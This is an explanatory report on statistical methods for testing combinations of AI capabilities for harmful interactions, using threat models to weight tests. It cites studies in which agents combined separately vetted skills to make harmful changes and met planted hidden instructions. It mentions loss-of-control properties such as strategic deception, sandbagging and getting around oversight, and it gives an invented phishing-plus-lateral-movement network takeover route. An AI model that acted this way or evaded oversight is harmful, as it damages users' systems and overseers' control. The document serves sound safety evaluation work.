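# Using Threat Models to Set Priorities When Testing Combinations of AI Capabilities for Danger

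## Testing combinations of capabilities without being misled by chance

AI developers and outside evaluators test systems for capabilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as finding holes in software or deceiving a supervisor. Many of these tests examine one capability at a time, but some harms need several at once. A system that does nothing alarming on each separate test may still do something alarming when it can use two capabilities in the same task. A *capability combination* is a set of two or more capabilities available to a system at once. Evaluators test it for an effect that none of the capabilities has alone.

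There are so many combinations of capabilities that an evaluator who tests them all at the usual standard of evidence will get many false alarms. Raising the standard enough to prevent false alarms would miss most real effects of moderate size. Evaluators can instead use *threat models*, which describe routes from a system's capabilities to a specific harm, to choose which combinations get a more lenient statistical threshold, while still limiting the overall rate of false discoveries. Statisticians have three main methods for this: the weighted Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, alpha-investing, and hierarchies of hypotheses that researchers register in advance. These methods are well established, but applying them to capability combinations is so far largely a proposal.

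### Four arms and one contrast

To test a pair of capabilities, A and B, an evaluator runs the same tasks under four conditions, or arms: the system has neither capability, only A, only B, or both. In practice, "having" a capability often means having access to a tool or add-on module, because an evaluator can easily grant or withhold these. An ability built into the model is much harder to remove for one arm and restore for the next.

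In each arm the evaluator records the share of runs that end in the harmful outcome. Call these shares p00 (neither), p10 (A only), p01 (B only) and p11 (both). Capability A on its own adds p10 − p00 to the rate of harm, and B adds p01 − p00. If the two effects simply add up, a system with both should cause harm at the rate p10 + p01 − p00. The *interaction* is whatever lies beyond that:

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

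The *null hypothesis* for a combination is that it has no harmful interaction, meaning this contrast is zero or less. If the four rates are 2%, 5%, 4% and 20%, the last would have been 7% had the separate effects simply added, so the interaction is 13 percentage points.

Flagging a pair whenever the system does worse with both capabilities than with either alone raises false alarms and misses real interactions. In the example just given, this rule would flag a rate of 7% even with no interaction. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tested the rule in a neighbouring field, the auditing of language models for bias against people who hold two marginalised identities. They built 150 synthetic datasets, each with 738 pairs of identity values and no interactions. With the kind of significance test auditors usually use, the rule flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset,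 while an additive comparison with strict error control flagged 0.09. They then planted interactions of known size. The additive comparison found 84% of them, while the rule found 32%, even after they had repaired its significance test. The rule missed interactions mostly where the two separate effects worked in different directions.

Testing a triple takes eight arms, since each of the three capabilities can be present or absent. The three-way interaction is the effect that remains after the evaluator accounts for the three single capabilities and the three pairs: p111 − p110 − p101 − p011 + p100 + p010 + p001 − p000.

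### The verdict can depend on the scale

Addition is only one idea of what "no interaction" means. Imagine that each capability opens its own route to the harm, that the routes succeed or fail independently, and that the harm occurs if either route works. If the harm never happens without A or B, the expected rate with both is then

p10 + p01 − p10 × p01

The product removes the runs in which both routes would have worked, which a plain sum counts twice. (If harm does sometimes happen without either capability, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p10)(1 − p01)/(1 − p00).)

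When each capability alone rarely causes harm, the choice of baseline hardly matters. At 2% each, the additive and either-route baselines differ by 0.04 percentage points, which no realistic evaluation could detect. At 40% each, the additive baseline is 80%, while the either-route baseline, which assumes the two routes to harm are independent, is 64%. Suppose a system with both capabilities causes harm in 70% of runs. An evaluator using the additive baseline would report that the capabilities interfere with each other, because the rate is 10 points lower than expected. An evaluator using the either-route baseline would report a harmful interaction, because the rate is 6 points higher than expected.

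As long as neither capability reduces harm by itself, the additive baseline is at least as high as the either-route baseline, so any pair that exceeds the first also exceeds the second. An evaluator who uses the additive baseline is therefore cautious about declaring interactions and may miss some where the single-capability rates are already high. Either baseline is defensible, but the evaluator has to choose one before seeing the results.

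Coarse scoring can also create spurious interactions. When Rahul and colleagues rounded their synthetic answers to the steps of a questionnaire scale, the rounding alone produced departures from additivity. Their own method then falsely flagged at least one interaction in 20% of datasets, against a target of 5%. The published alternatives they tried did so in at least 73%.

### Skills that are harmless alone

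Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, ran the four-arm design on AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, tests *skills*, which are add-on modules that give an agent a procedure for some kind of work. Security reviewers typically vet skills one by one. In the relevant part of the benchmark, each of 150 cases pairs a skill that only looks things up (A) with a skill that can change something (B) in a simulated environment. Nine models each ran every case five times per arm, so each model had 750 runs per arm. A run counted as harmful only if the environment recorded the harmful change, not if the model only talked about a risky action.

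The average rate of harm was 0% with neither skill, 0% with A only, 1.4% with B only and 33.6% with both. The additive contrast is 32.2 points. The excess over the either-route baseline of 1.4% is also 32.2 points, so the choice of scale makes no difference here. In a fifth condition, the instructions told the agent to use both skills. The rate rose only to 35.9%, so the agents needed little prompting to combine them.

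Results for individual models varied widely around this average, however. With both skills, DeepSeek-V4 reached 91.5%, MiniMax-M2.7 75.5%, GPT-5.5 48.1% and GPT-5.4 4.4%. Two of the nine models showed no rise. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 1.7% with only B to 1.3% with both, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 1.2% to zero. Interactions between skills are specific to each system, so a finding about one model is at most weak evidence about another.

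Xie and colleagues counted a run only when the agent found a target with one skill and then acted on that same target with the other. An agent with a single skill therefore had hardly any way to score, and the near-zero results in the single-skill arms do not rule out harm by other paths. The study is strong evidence that agents will combine skills that passed separate review, but weaker evidence about how much total harm the pairing adds. The 750 runs also amount to fewer than 750 independent observations, because five attempts at the same case tend to have similar outcomes.

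### Hazards that overlap

The opposite pattern turns up too. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks in everyday apps such as email and payments and planted four hazards in the agent's surroundings:

- a message in which someone other than the user asks for a change to the task
- an instruction hidden in a record
- a request that would take the agent into an app outside the task
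- an error that leaves it unclear whether an action went through

The study tested 16 models on each task with no hazard, with each suitable hazard alone, and with all the suitable hazards together. Hazards are features of the environment, not capabilities, but the same arithmetic applies to combinations of capabilities.

The average pass rate fell from 69.5% with no hazard to 31.3% with all four, a loss of 38.2 points. The losses from each hazard alone add up to 67.3 points. The combined loss is much smaller, which Lia and Dipta attribute to the hazards often breaking the same tasks. A task that two hazards each break counts twice in the sum but only once in the combined loss.

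How much less again depends on the scale. If the losses from each hazard simply added up, the agents would pass about 2% of tasks with all four hazards, and they did 29 points better than that. If each hazard removed passes independently of the others, the pass rate would be 21.4%, and the agents did 10 points better. For some models, the additive baseline predicts an impossible pass rate. GPT-5.6 sol passed 92.5% of tasks with no hazard, and its separate losses sum to 125.5 points, so the predicted pass rate is minus 33%.

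However, of the specific failures that Lia and Dipta's grader flagged in the runs with all hazards, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs, a figure they treat as an upper bound. So a broad outcome like the pass rate can show hazards overlapping even when some particular failures arise only when hazards coincide. This is a reason for safety evaluations to measure the specific harm rather than general success. Lia and Dipta's six-arm design also cannot show which hazards overlap with which. That would require testing the six pairs and four triples as well, for 16 arms in all.

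Ceilings produce the same kind of shortfall in a plain four-arm test. *ClawsBench* (2026) reports tests of two scaffolds (support structures around a model), separately and together, on office-type work. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in one agent framework, each scaffold alone raised task success, by 47 and 54 points, and the interaction was −51 points because either one lifted the model most of the way to the ceiling and left the other little to add. A negative interaction on an unsafe outcome can also mean that a safeguard is working. For unsafe actions, the interaction was −27.5 points in one setup and −21.9 in another because one scaffold curbed unsafe behaviour that the other had caused.

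### Hundreds of pairs

Evaluators don't need delicate statistics to judge a 32-point interaction in a single pair. Chance becomes a problem when they search many combinations. A system with 30 capabilities worth testing has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 27,405 sets of four. Suppose that 20 of the 435 pairs appear in threat models as plausible routes to harm. These are the *flagged* combinations, and the other 415 are *unanticipated*. This example is used throughout.

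For each pair, the evaluator computes a *p-value*, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or lower. A rejection is called a *discovery*, or a *false discovery* if the null hypothesis is true. A true null hypothesis is rejected 5% of the time, so even if none of the 435 pairs interacts, the evaluator should expect about 22 false discoveries (435 × 0.05 = 21.75). Testing the triples would add another 203.

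The oldest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, in which the evaluator divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 435 pairs, each test must reach a p-value of about 0.000115 or lower. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm, the *family-wise error rate*, at 5% or below. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good language models and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons showed a spurious difference in 19.2% of simulations without correction and in 4.2% with Bonferroni. On real scores from six models, 5 of 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 did afterwards.

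The Bonferroni correction reduces *power*, the probability that the evaluator detects a real interaction of a given size. Suppose the true rate of harm is 5% in the three arms without the full pair and 15% in the arm with both capabilities, and each arm has 200 runs. A one-sided test at 0.05 has a power of about 86%, but at the Bonferroni threshold for 435 pairs the power is about 17%. To get it back to 80%, the evaluator needs roughly 550 runs per arm, compared with 170 for an uncorrected test. Even if all the pairs share one control arm and 30 single-capability arms, the total is about 258,000 runs instead of 78,000. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that Bonferroni over 40 comparisons of language models multiplies the required sample by about 2.1. For 435 one-sided tests the factor is 3.3.

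Measuring an interaction takes many runs because the estimate combines the noise in four measured rates. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) tested whether reminding an agent to check permissions matters more when the evidence about permissions is harder to reach. After 2,784 runs with six models, they estimated the interaction at −2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to +0.9. Four of the six models were almost always safe, which left little room for an effect to show.

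### The false discovery rate and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Someone screening 435 pairs may not need a guarantee against even one mistake. A discovery in a screen usually leads to a closer look, and a few wasted follow-ups are tolerable if most of them find something. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) expresses this. It is the expected share of discoveries that are false, counted as zero when there are no discoveries. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure for controlling it in 1995. The evaluator chooses a ceiling q, often 0.05, and then takes four steps with the m p-values:

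1. Sort them from smallest to largest and number them, so that the smallest has rank 1.
2. For each rank i, compute the threshold (i/m) × q.
3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject the null hypothesis at that rank and at every smaller rank.

Here is the procedure on ten invented p-values with q = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? |
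|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.380 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.640 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.050 | no |

Rank 4 is the highest rank whose p-value meets its threshold, so the evaluator makes four discoveries. These include the result at rank 3, even though its p-value misses its own threshold. The evaluator would make six discoveries with no correction and only one with the Bonferroni correction, whose threshold here is 0.005.

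If no pair interacts, every discovery is false, so an FDR of at most 5% means at most a 5% chance of making any discovery, compared with the 22 false alarms of the uncorrected search. But the guarantee applies to an average over repetitions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a paper on models that tell users what they want to hear, notes of its own results that the procedure bounds the expected share of false rejections but does not identify which rejections are false.

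The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or to depend on each other in a suitably positive way. Pair tests that share an arm are not independent, but their dependence is of this harmless kind as long as runs in different arms are independent of each other. The shared arm enters both contrasts with the same sign, so a chance fluctuation in it moves both results in the same direction.

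Benjamini-Hochberg helps least when real effects are rare, because its threshold relaxes only as discoveries accumulate. If ten of the 435 pairs pass, the threshold is about 0.00115, and the power in the earlier example is about 37%. If only one pair interacts, it must usually reach the first threshold, 0.000115, which is the same as Bonferroni's. Harmful interactions between capabilities may well be this rare. Evaluators could instead test only the 20 flagged pairs. Bonferroni over 20 tests gives a threshold of 0.0025 and raises the power from 17% to 47%, but this leaves the other 415 pairs untested.

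### How AI evaluators correct for multiple tests now

Several papers from 2026 use the plain Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which treats every test the same regardless of prior beliefs about it. The sycophancy paper pools all 166 of its tests, and 77 remain significant at q = 0.05. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, ran 60 tests on how edits to a prompt relate to a model's performance. Eleven had p-values below 0.05, but only two remained significant after correction. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied the procedure to 100 tests for each model they studied, and about 95% of the tests passed. The correction removes very few findings where strong effects are common, but most of the apparent findings where effects are few or weak. A search for dangerous combinations is probably more like Gong and Wen's study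 than Ajayi and colleagues'.

Other studies control the family-wise error rate. The *ClawsBench* analysis applies the Holm method, a refinement of Bonferroni that loosens the threshold a little after each rejection, to families of 12 tests that include the interactions. Zhao and Lin use Holm across six models for their main comparisons. Holm adds little power over Bonferroni. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for AI evaluation, reports a power of 21.9% for Holm and 21.0% for Bonferroni on simulated yes-or-no scores.

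Researchers also disagree about which tests to correct together. The sycophancy paper treats everything it reports as one family, on the grounds that the FDR is a property of the whole set of comparisons. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) applies the procedure separately within families of 20 tests and leaves a small group of other tests uncorrected. This choice would matter a lot for capability combinations, since 435 pairs on nine models make 3,915 tests, and an evaluator could reasonably pool them all or correct each model's tests separately.

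Some papers do not correct for multiple comparisons. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports 18 significance tests at 0.05, including tests of interactions, and justifies the lack of correction on the ground that each result comes with its own effect size and standard error. Those figures help a reader judge a single result, but they do not reduce the chance that at least one of the 18 tests gives a false positive. The paper also discloses that two borderline interaction tests were rerun on a larger dataset because the first results were inconclusive, which raises the false-positive rate further. Reporting standards are moving the other way. The template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes questions about how evaluators chose their sample size, how they handled multiple comparisons and which hypotheses they specified in advance.

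Few people have tested combinations of the dangerous capabilities themselves, so there are far fewer results to correct for chance. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that threat models connect with humans losing control of an AI system, including strategic deception, autonomous replication and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances). They collected studies only up to August 2025. They found that evaluators treat each property largely in isolation, although eight properties make only 28 pairs. A result on one property can change what a result on another means. For instance, a model that cannot tell a test from real use may be unable to underperform on purpose. Uuk and colleagues conclude that the existing ratings may understate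 or overstate the risk, and they decline to combine the eight into a single estimate because no validated model describes how they work together.

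## From a threat model to a weight for each combination

A threat model specifies who would act (the AI system itself, if it acts alone), the target, the steps of the attack, what the system must be able to do at each step, and any outside conditions, such as access to a laboratory. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, the evaluations for biological weapons follow five stages, from having the idea to releasing the biological agent.

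There is often more than one way to cause the same harm. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, therefore gives each threat model several *requirement sets*. Each set lists the minimum level a system must reach in each of several capabilities, and a system that meets any one set poses the threat. To find a system's level in one capability, Irregular runs tests of increasing difficulty and notes where the success rate drops below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 10%.

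Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks without human help. A system that can only write targeted phishing messages does not pose this threat. The risk rises sharply if the system also has basic skill in exploiting software and in *lateral movement* (spreading from one computer to others in the same network).

This approach measures each level separately, so it assumes that a system with all the required skills can use them together, which is not always true. In the skill-pairing study by Xie and colleagues, some models with both skills caused harm in most runs, and others almost never did. An evaluator can therefore use a requirement set to decide where to look for an interaction, but still has to run the arms to find out whether there is one.

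### Minimal unsafe sets

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives requirement sets a mathematical form. In an ordinary graph of capabilities, an arrow from one to another means that the first is enough to produce the second. Spera uses a *directed hypergraph*, in which an arrow can start from a whole set of capabilities and takes effect only when every member of the set is present. The evaluator writes down these arrows as rules, lists the forbidden outcomes, and checks any set of capabilities like this:

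1. Start with the capabilities in the set.
2. Find every rule whose conditions are all present, and add its result.
3. Repeat until no rule adds anything new.
4. Call the set unsafe if a forbidden outcome has appeared.

A *minimal unsafe set* is an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one of its members.

Take an invented system with four capabilities: phishing, finding software vulnerabilities, writing exploits for them, and lateral movement. The forbidden outcome is control of a company's network. There are three rules:

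- phishing gives a foothold in the network
- finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits together give a foothold
- a foothold and lateral movement together give control of the network

Four capabilities make 16 possible sets, counting the empty one. Five are unsafe, but only two of those are minimal. One is phishing with lateral movement, and the other is finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and lateral movement. The other three unsafe sets each add at least one capability to a minimal set.

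An evaluator should expect interactions in the minimal sets. If an unsafe set always leads to harm and a safe set never does, both minimal sets have an interaction of 100 percentage points on the additive baseline. Adding vulnerability-finding to phishing and lateral movement makes a triple that is as dangerous as the pair, but the three-way interaction is zero because the pair already accounts for the harm. The set of all four has an interaction of −100 points because it contains both minimal sets, and adding their interactions counts the same harm twice.

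Testing only pairs can miss a larger minimal set. In the three-part set, no two members do anything without the third, so a four-arm test of any pair with everything else switched off would find no effect. The evaluator can instead test all three together in eight arms, or test two in four arms with the third switched on throughout.

Spera proves that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one, and that this cannot happen if every rule has only one condition. The proof needs only two capabilities and one forbidden outcome, and Spera acknowledges that the pattern was already familiar in logic and computer security. Spera also shows that a group of agents, each safe alone, is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. This second result is more useful to evaluators because a list of minimal unsafe sets drawn up for one system can also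 serve for several systems working together.

Rules with several conditions are common in ordinary work. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks of tool use. Those tasks were not chosen for being harmful, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many dangerous combinations exist.

The formalism simplifies in ways that matter for testing. It treats each rule as either working or failing, whereas real systems succeed some of the time. In the formalism, adding a capability can never make a set safer, but in the *ClawsBench* tests one scaffold curbed unsafe behaviour that the other had caused. The method can also find only sets that follow from the rules someone has written down.

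### From requirement sets to weights

A *weight* multiplies a combination's rejection threshold, so a pair with a weight of 2 can pass with a p-value twice as large as it would otherwise need. An evaluator can get from threat models to weights in five steps:

1. List the requirement sets of every threat model, and delete any set that contains a smaller one.
2. Mark the combinations on the list as flagged.
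3. Give every combination a raw score, higher where an interaction is more plausible.
4. Divide each score by the average score, so that the weights average one.
5. Record the weights before testing begins, and don't change them afterwards.

In the running example, 20 of 435 pairs are flagged. The simplest scoring scheme is binary, with perhaps 10 for a flagged pair and 1 for any other. The scores add up to 615 and average about 1.41, and dividing each score by the average gives weights of 7.07 and 0.71. A graded scheme also gives flagged pairs different scores, for instance based on how detailed their threat models are. The table shows how each scheme changes the Bonferroni threshold. The scores are invented.

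| Scheme | Pairs | Raw score | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | all 435 | 1 | 1 | 0.000115 |
| Binary | 20 flagged | 10 | 7.07 | 0.000813 |
| Binary | 415 others | 1 | 0.71 | 0.000081 |
| Graded | 5 with detailed threat models | 20 | 14.75 | 0.001695 |
| Graded | 15 with sketchy threat models | 5 | 3.69 | 0.000424 |
| Graded | 415 others | 1 | 0.74 | 0.000085 |

The weights have to average one because they divide up a fixed error budget. In each scheme, the thresholds of all 435 pairs still add up to 0.05. Under binary scoring, the flagged pairs make up about 5% of the tests and receive 33% of the budget. The weighted Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also limits the false discovery rate when the weights average one.

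Binary weights are easier to defend because the only question is whether a pair belongs on the list. Graded weights use more knowledge, but each grade is a further judgement that can be disputed. In both schemes, unflagged pairs should keep a weight above zero, because testing can never reveal a danger in a pair with zero weight.

The last step, fixing the weights in advance, is essential. Suppose none of the 435 pairs interacts, but the evaluator looks at the results first and then puts the whole budget on the pair with the smallest p-value. That pair's threshold rises to 0.05. With 435 independent tests, at least one p-value will almost certainly be that low, and the evaluator will report a false discovery. Subtler adjustments also make false discoveries more likely, though by less. Results from an earlier model can inform the weights for a new one, as long as the evaluator doesn't use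 the new model's runs to set them.

### Asking experts how likely an interaction is

Raw scores can come from experts' probabilities. The question should be one that the test can answer, such as: "What is the chance that having both capabilities raises the rate of this harm by at least 10 percentage points more than their separate effects would?" Few experts could judge 435 pairs with any care. They could judge the 20 flagged pairs and a random sample of the others, and the average for the sample could then stand for all 415. If the flagged pairs average 5% and the others 0.5%, scores of 10 and 1 follow directly. (Scores in proportion to probability are simple, but they don't always give the most power, which also depends on how large the interactions are.)

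In the *Delphi method*, which forecasters have used since the 1950s, an organiser collects each expert's answer privately, shows the whole group the anonymous answers and reasons, and lets everyone revise. If the experts still disagree, the organiser needs a formula to combine their answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of an interaction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 15.6% and the median is 5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives about 7%. The choice of formula could therefore change the pair's raw score threefold, so the evaluator should fix the formula along with the weights.

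Disagreement between experts grows when they estimate the probability of each step in a threat model and multiply the results. If a route has four independent steps, an expert who gives each step a 30% chance gets 0.8% for the whole route, while one who gives each step 70% gets 24%, about thirty times as much. An evaluator facing such a spread may do better with two or three broad grades than with precise-looking weights.

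AI developers already make some similar estimates. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber attacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. But those estimates cover whole areas of risk, and an evaluator would need a probability for each combination.

### Plausibility and importance

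The weights described so far reflect how plausible an interaction is. In 1997 Benjamini and Hochberg proposed weights that reflect how much an error about each hypothesis matters. With these importance weights, the procedure controls a weighted false discovery rate instead of the ordinary one. The weighted rate is the expected share of the discoveries' total importance that comes from false discoveries.

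The two rates can differ widely. Suppose an evaluator makes 14 discoveries, four with an importance of 10 and ten with an importance of 1, for a total importance of 50. If four of the minor discoveries are false, they make up 29% of the discoveries but only 8% of the total importance. If the only false discovery is a major one, it makes up 7% of the discoveries and 20% of the total importance.

Confusing plausibility with importance can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an evaluator gives 20 pairs a score of 10 because the harm would be catastrophic, then uses the scores to multiply thresholds. Each of these pairs now has a threshold of 0.000813. In the earlier power example with 200 runs per arm, a real interaction passes that threshold about 33% of the time, while a pair with no interaction passes at most 0.08% of the time. If 5% of pairs like these really interact, about 4% of the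 discoveries among them will be false. But if they are no more likely to interact than other pairs, and the true share is 0.5%, about a third will be false.

The overall guarantee still holds in the second case, because most such evaluations would produce no discoveries and count as zero. But a reader who thinks the high weight means experts expected the interaction will trust the discovery too much. These false alarms would also concern the most catastrophic harms, where acting on a mistake may have very serious consequences.

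Evaluators still have good reason to search harder for catastrophic interactions, because missing one is worse than missing a minor one. The 1997 weights don't address this directly, since they weight false alarms, not misses. An evaluator could instead multiply each pair's probability by a severity score and use the product as the raw score. The evaluator should publish the probability and severity separately, so that readers can see whether a pair got its lenient threshold because experts thought an interaction was likely or because they thought it would be severe.

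### What company frameworks and the EU Code require

The major developers already write threat models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must describe the threat models the company assesses and its criteria for choosing them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its critical thresholds at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need. This set is close to Spera's minimal unsafe set, although most thresholds describe one overall level of ability in a field such as cyber attack.

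All three companies have thresholds or warnings that involve several capabilities at once. Google DeepMind has one for models whose situational awareness and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) are strong enough that the company cannot rule out the models significantly undermining human control. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Only autonomy and subterfuge are capabilities in the sense used here, since reliance and access depend on how people use the system. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass its safeguards, which could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

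OpenAI deliberately keeps its capability categories separate. It defines autonomous replication as a model surviving and spreading without human help, and without using capabilities from the categories that the company already tracks, such as cybersecurity. A model that could replicate only by hacking would therefore fall outside the definition.

These rules may soon change. In August, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had added safety cases to its reviews by November.

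In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The Code includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, under which developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They may give a probability distribution and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Developers could also set weights jointly. Under the same chapter, they write scenarios for each major risk they identify, model the risk and estimate it. According to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, this modelling should inform the design of evaluations.

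Outside checks would matter a great deal if threat models set statistical thresholds, because a developer that left a pair off the list, by mistake or on purpose, would more than halve the chance of an unwelcome finding. With the binary weights and the 200-run example above, the chance of detection is about 33% for a flagged pair and about 15% for an unflagged one.

Current requirements for outside review leave the companies a lot of discretion. An internal group at OpenAI approves the threat models, and outsiders test its AI models "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind involves external experts "as needed", and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version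 omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which discusses an earlier version of the policy, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

The EU Code is stricter. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, it requires independent external evaluations unless the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator or can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies. But evaluators who only test a finished model might never see the list of requirement sets, so a weighted search would need someone independent to review the list before testing starts.

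No published AI evaluation appears to have turned threat models into statistical weights. Irregular's requirement sets and Google DeepMind's minimal sets come closest, but both are used to decide how capable a system must be before it counts as dangerous, whereas weights would determine how much evidence an evaluator needs before reporting an interaction.

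## The weighted Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Under weighted Bonferroni, a pair's threshold stays the same however many other pairs turn out to interact. The weighted Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses the same weights, but its thresholds loosen as discoveries accumulate, as they do in the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, set it out for fields such as genetics and brain imaging, where researchers test thousands of hypotheses and have some idea which ones will turn out false. It has three steps:

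1. Before seeing any results, give every test a positive weight, so that the weights average one.
2. Divide each p-value by its test's weight to get a *weighted p-value*.
3. Apply the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the weighted p-values.

A hypothetical example has ten tests and a ceiling of q = 0.10. Threat models flag two of the combinations, which get a weight of 3 each. The other eight get 0.5 each, so the weights add up to ten.

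| Combination | p-value | Weight | Weighted p-value | Threshold at its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.021 | 3 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Flagged | 0.045 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Unflagged | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Seven other unflagged | above 0.3 | 0.5 | above 0.6 | at most 0.100 |

The weighted procedure makes three discoveries, while the ordinary procedure makes only one, the unflagged combination. In the ordinary procedure, 0.009 is below the first threshold of 0.010, but 0.021 and 0.045 exceed the next two thresholds, 0.020 and 0.030. The unflagged combination passes the weighted procedure only because the two flagged ones do. Its weighted p-value of 0.018 would have failed at rank 1, where the threshold is 0.010.

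Now suppose the threat models were wrong, and both flagged combinations have p-values of 0.4. The ordinary procedure still finds the unflagged combination. The weighted procedure finds nothing, because the unflagged combination now has the smallest weighted p-value, so it must meet the threshold of 0.010, and it does not.

### Why the guarantee holds

For m tests with a ceiling of q, Genovese and colleagues proved that

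FDR ≤ (q/m) × (the sum of the weights of the true null hypotheses)

The weights of all m tests add up to m, so the right-hand side is never more than q.

The proof considers one true null hypothesis at a time. Let its weight be w. Imagine setting its p-value to zero, so that the procedure is certain to reject it, and count the discoveries the procedure would then make. Call this number k. It depends only on the other tests. With the real p-value, the procedure rejects the hypothesis exactly when that p-value is at or below w × k × q/m, and in that case it makes k discoveries in total. If the tests are independent, the chance of this is at most w × k × q/m. The false discovery is then one of k, so on average it adds at most

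(1/k) × (w × k × q/m) = w × q/m

to the false discovery rate. The number k has cancelled out, and adding up the contributions of all the true null hypotheses gives the theorem.

The argument requires valid p-values, meaning that a true null hypothesis produces a p-value of t or lower with probability at most t. It also requires independent tests and weights that don't depend on the p-values. The weights don't have to be good, so an evaluator who flags combinations at random gets the same protection against false discoveries as one who uses the best threat models, and loses only power.

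Good weights lower the false discovery rate below the ceiling because they leave less weight on the true null hypotheses. In the ten-test example, if both flagged combinations interact and the other eight do not, the true nulls have a total weight of 4 and the rate is at most 4%. If none of the ten interacts, the rate is at most 10%.

In the running example of 435 pairs with q = 0.05, the thresholds for a single discovery are the same as under weighted Bonferroni. For five discoveries, they are five times as high, at about 0.0041 for flagged pairs and 0.0004 for the rest. At these thresholds, the power to detect an interaction of 10 percentage points with 200 runs per arm is about 53% for a flagged pair and 27% for an unflagged one, compared with 33% and 15% under weighted Bonferroni. As with the ordinary procedure, the advantage mostly disappears if there are only one or two interactions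 to find.

### How much power good and bad guesses bring

Genovese and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data that weren't modeled on any particular science. They drew test statistics from normal distributions, made 5% or 10% of the effects real, and flagged an equal share of the tests. A flagged test had 2, 5 or 10 times the weight of an unflagged one. They measured the quality of the guessing by dividing the chance that a real effect is flagged by the chance that a true null is flagged. They varied this ratio from 0, where no real effect is flagged, to 100; a ratio of 1 means the flags are random. They repeated each configuration 10,000 times.

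Apart from simulation noise, the false discovery rate never exceeded its ceiling. Power rose substantially when the ratio was above 1 and fell only a little when it was below 1, even at 0. Good weights raised power at least as much as knowing the exact share of null hypotheses that are true, and often much more. Many other refinements of Benjamini-Hochberg try to estimate that share.

The ratio for capability pairs is unknown, but expert estimates imply a value. If each flagged pair has a 5% chance of interacting and each unflagged pair has a 0.5% chance, as in the elicitation example, the evaluator should expect one real interaction among the 20 flagged pairs and about two among the other 415. A real interaction then has about a 33% chance of being flagged and a true null about 4.4%, a ratio of 7.4. If the experts are right, this ratio is well inside the range where weighting helped.

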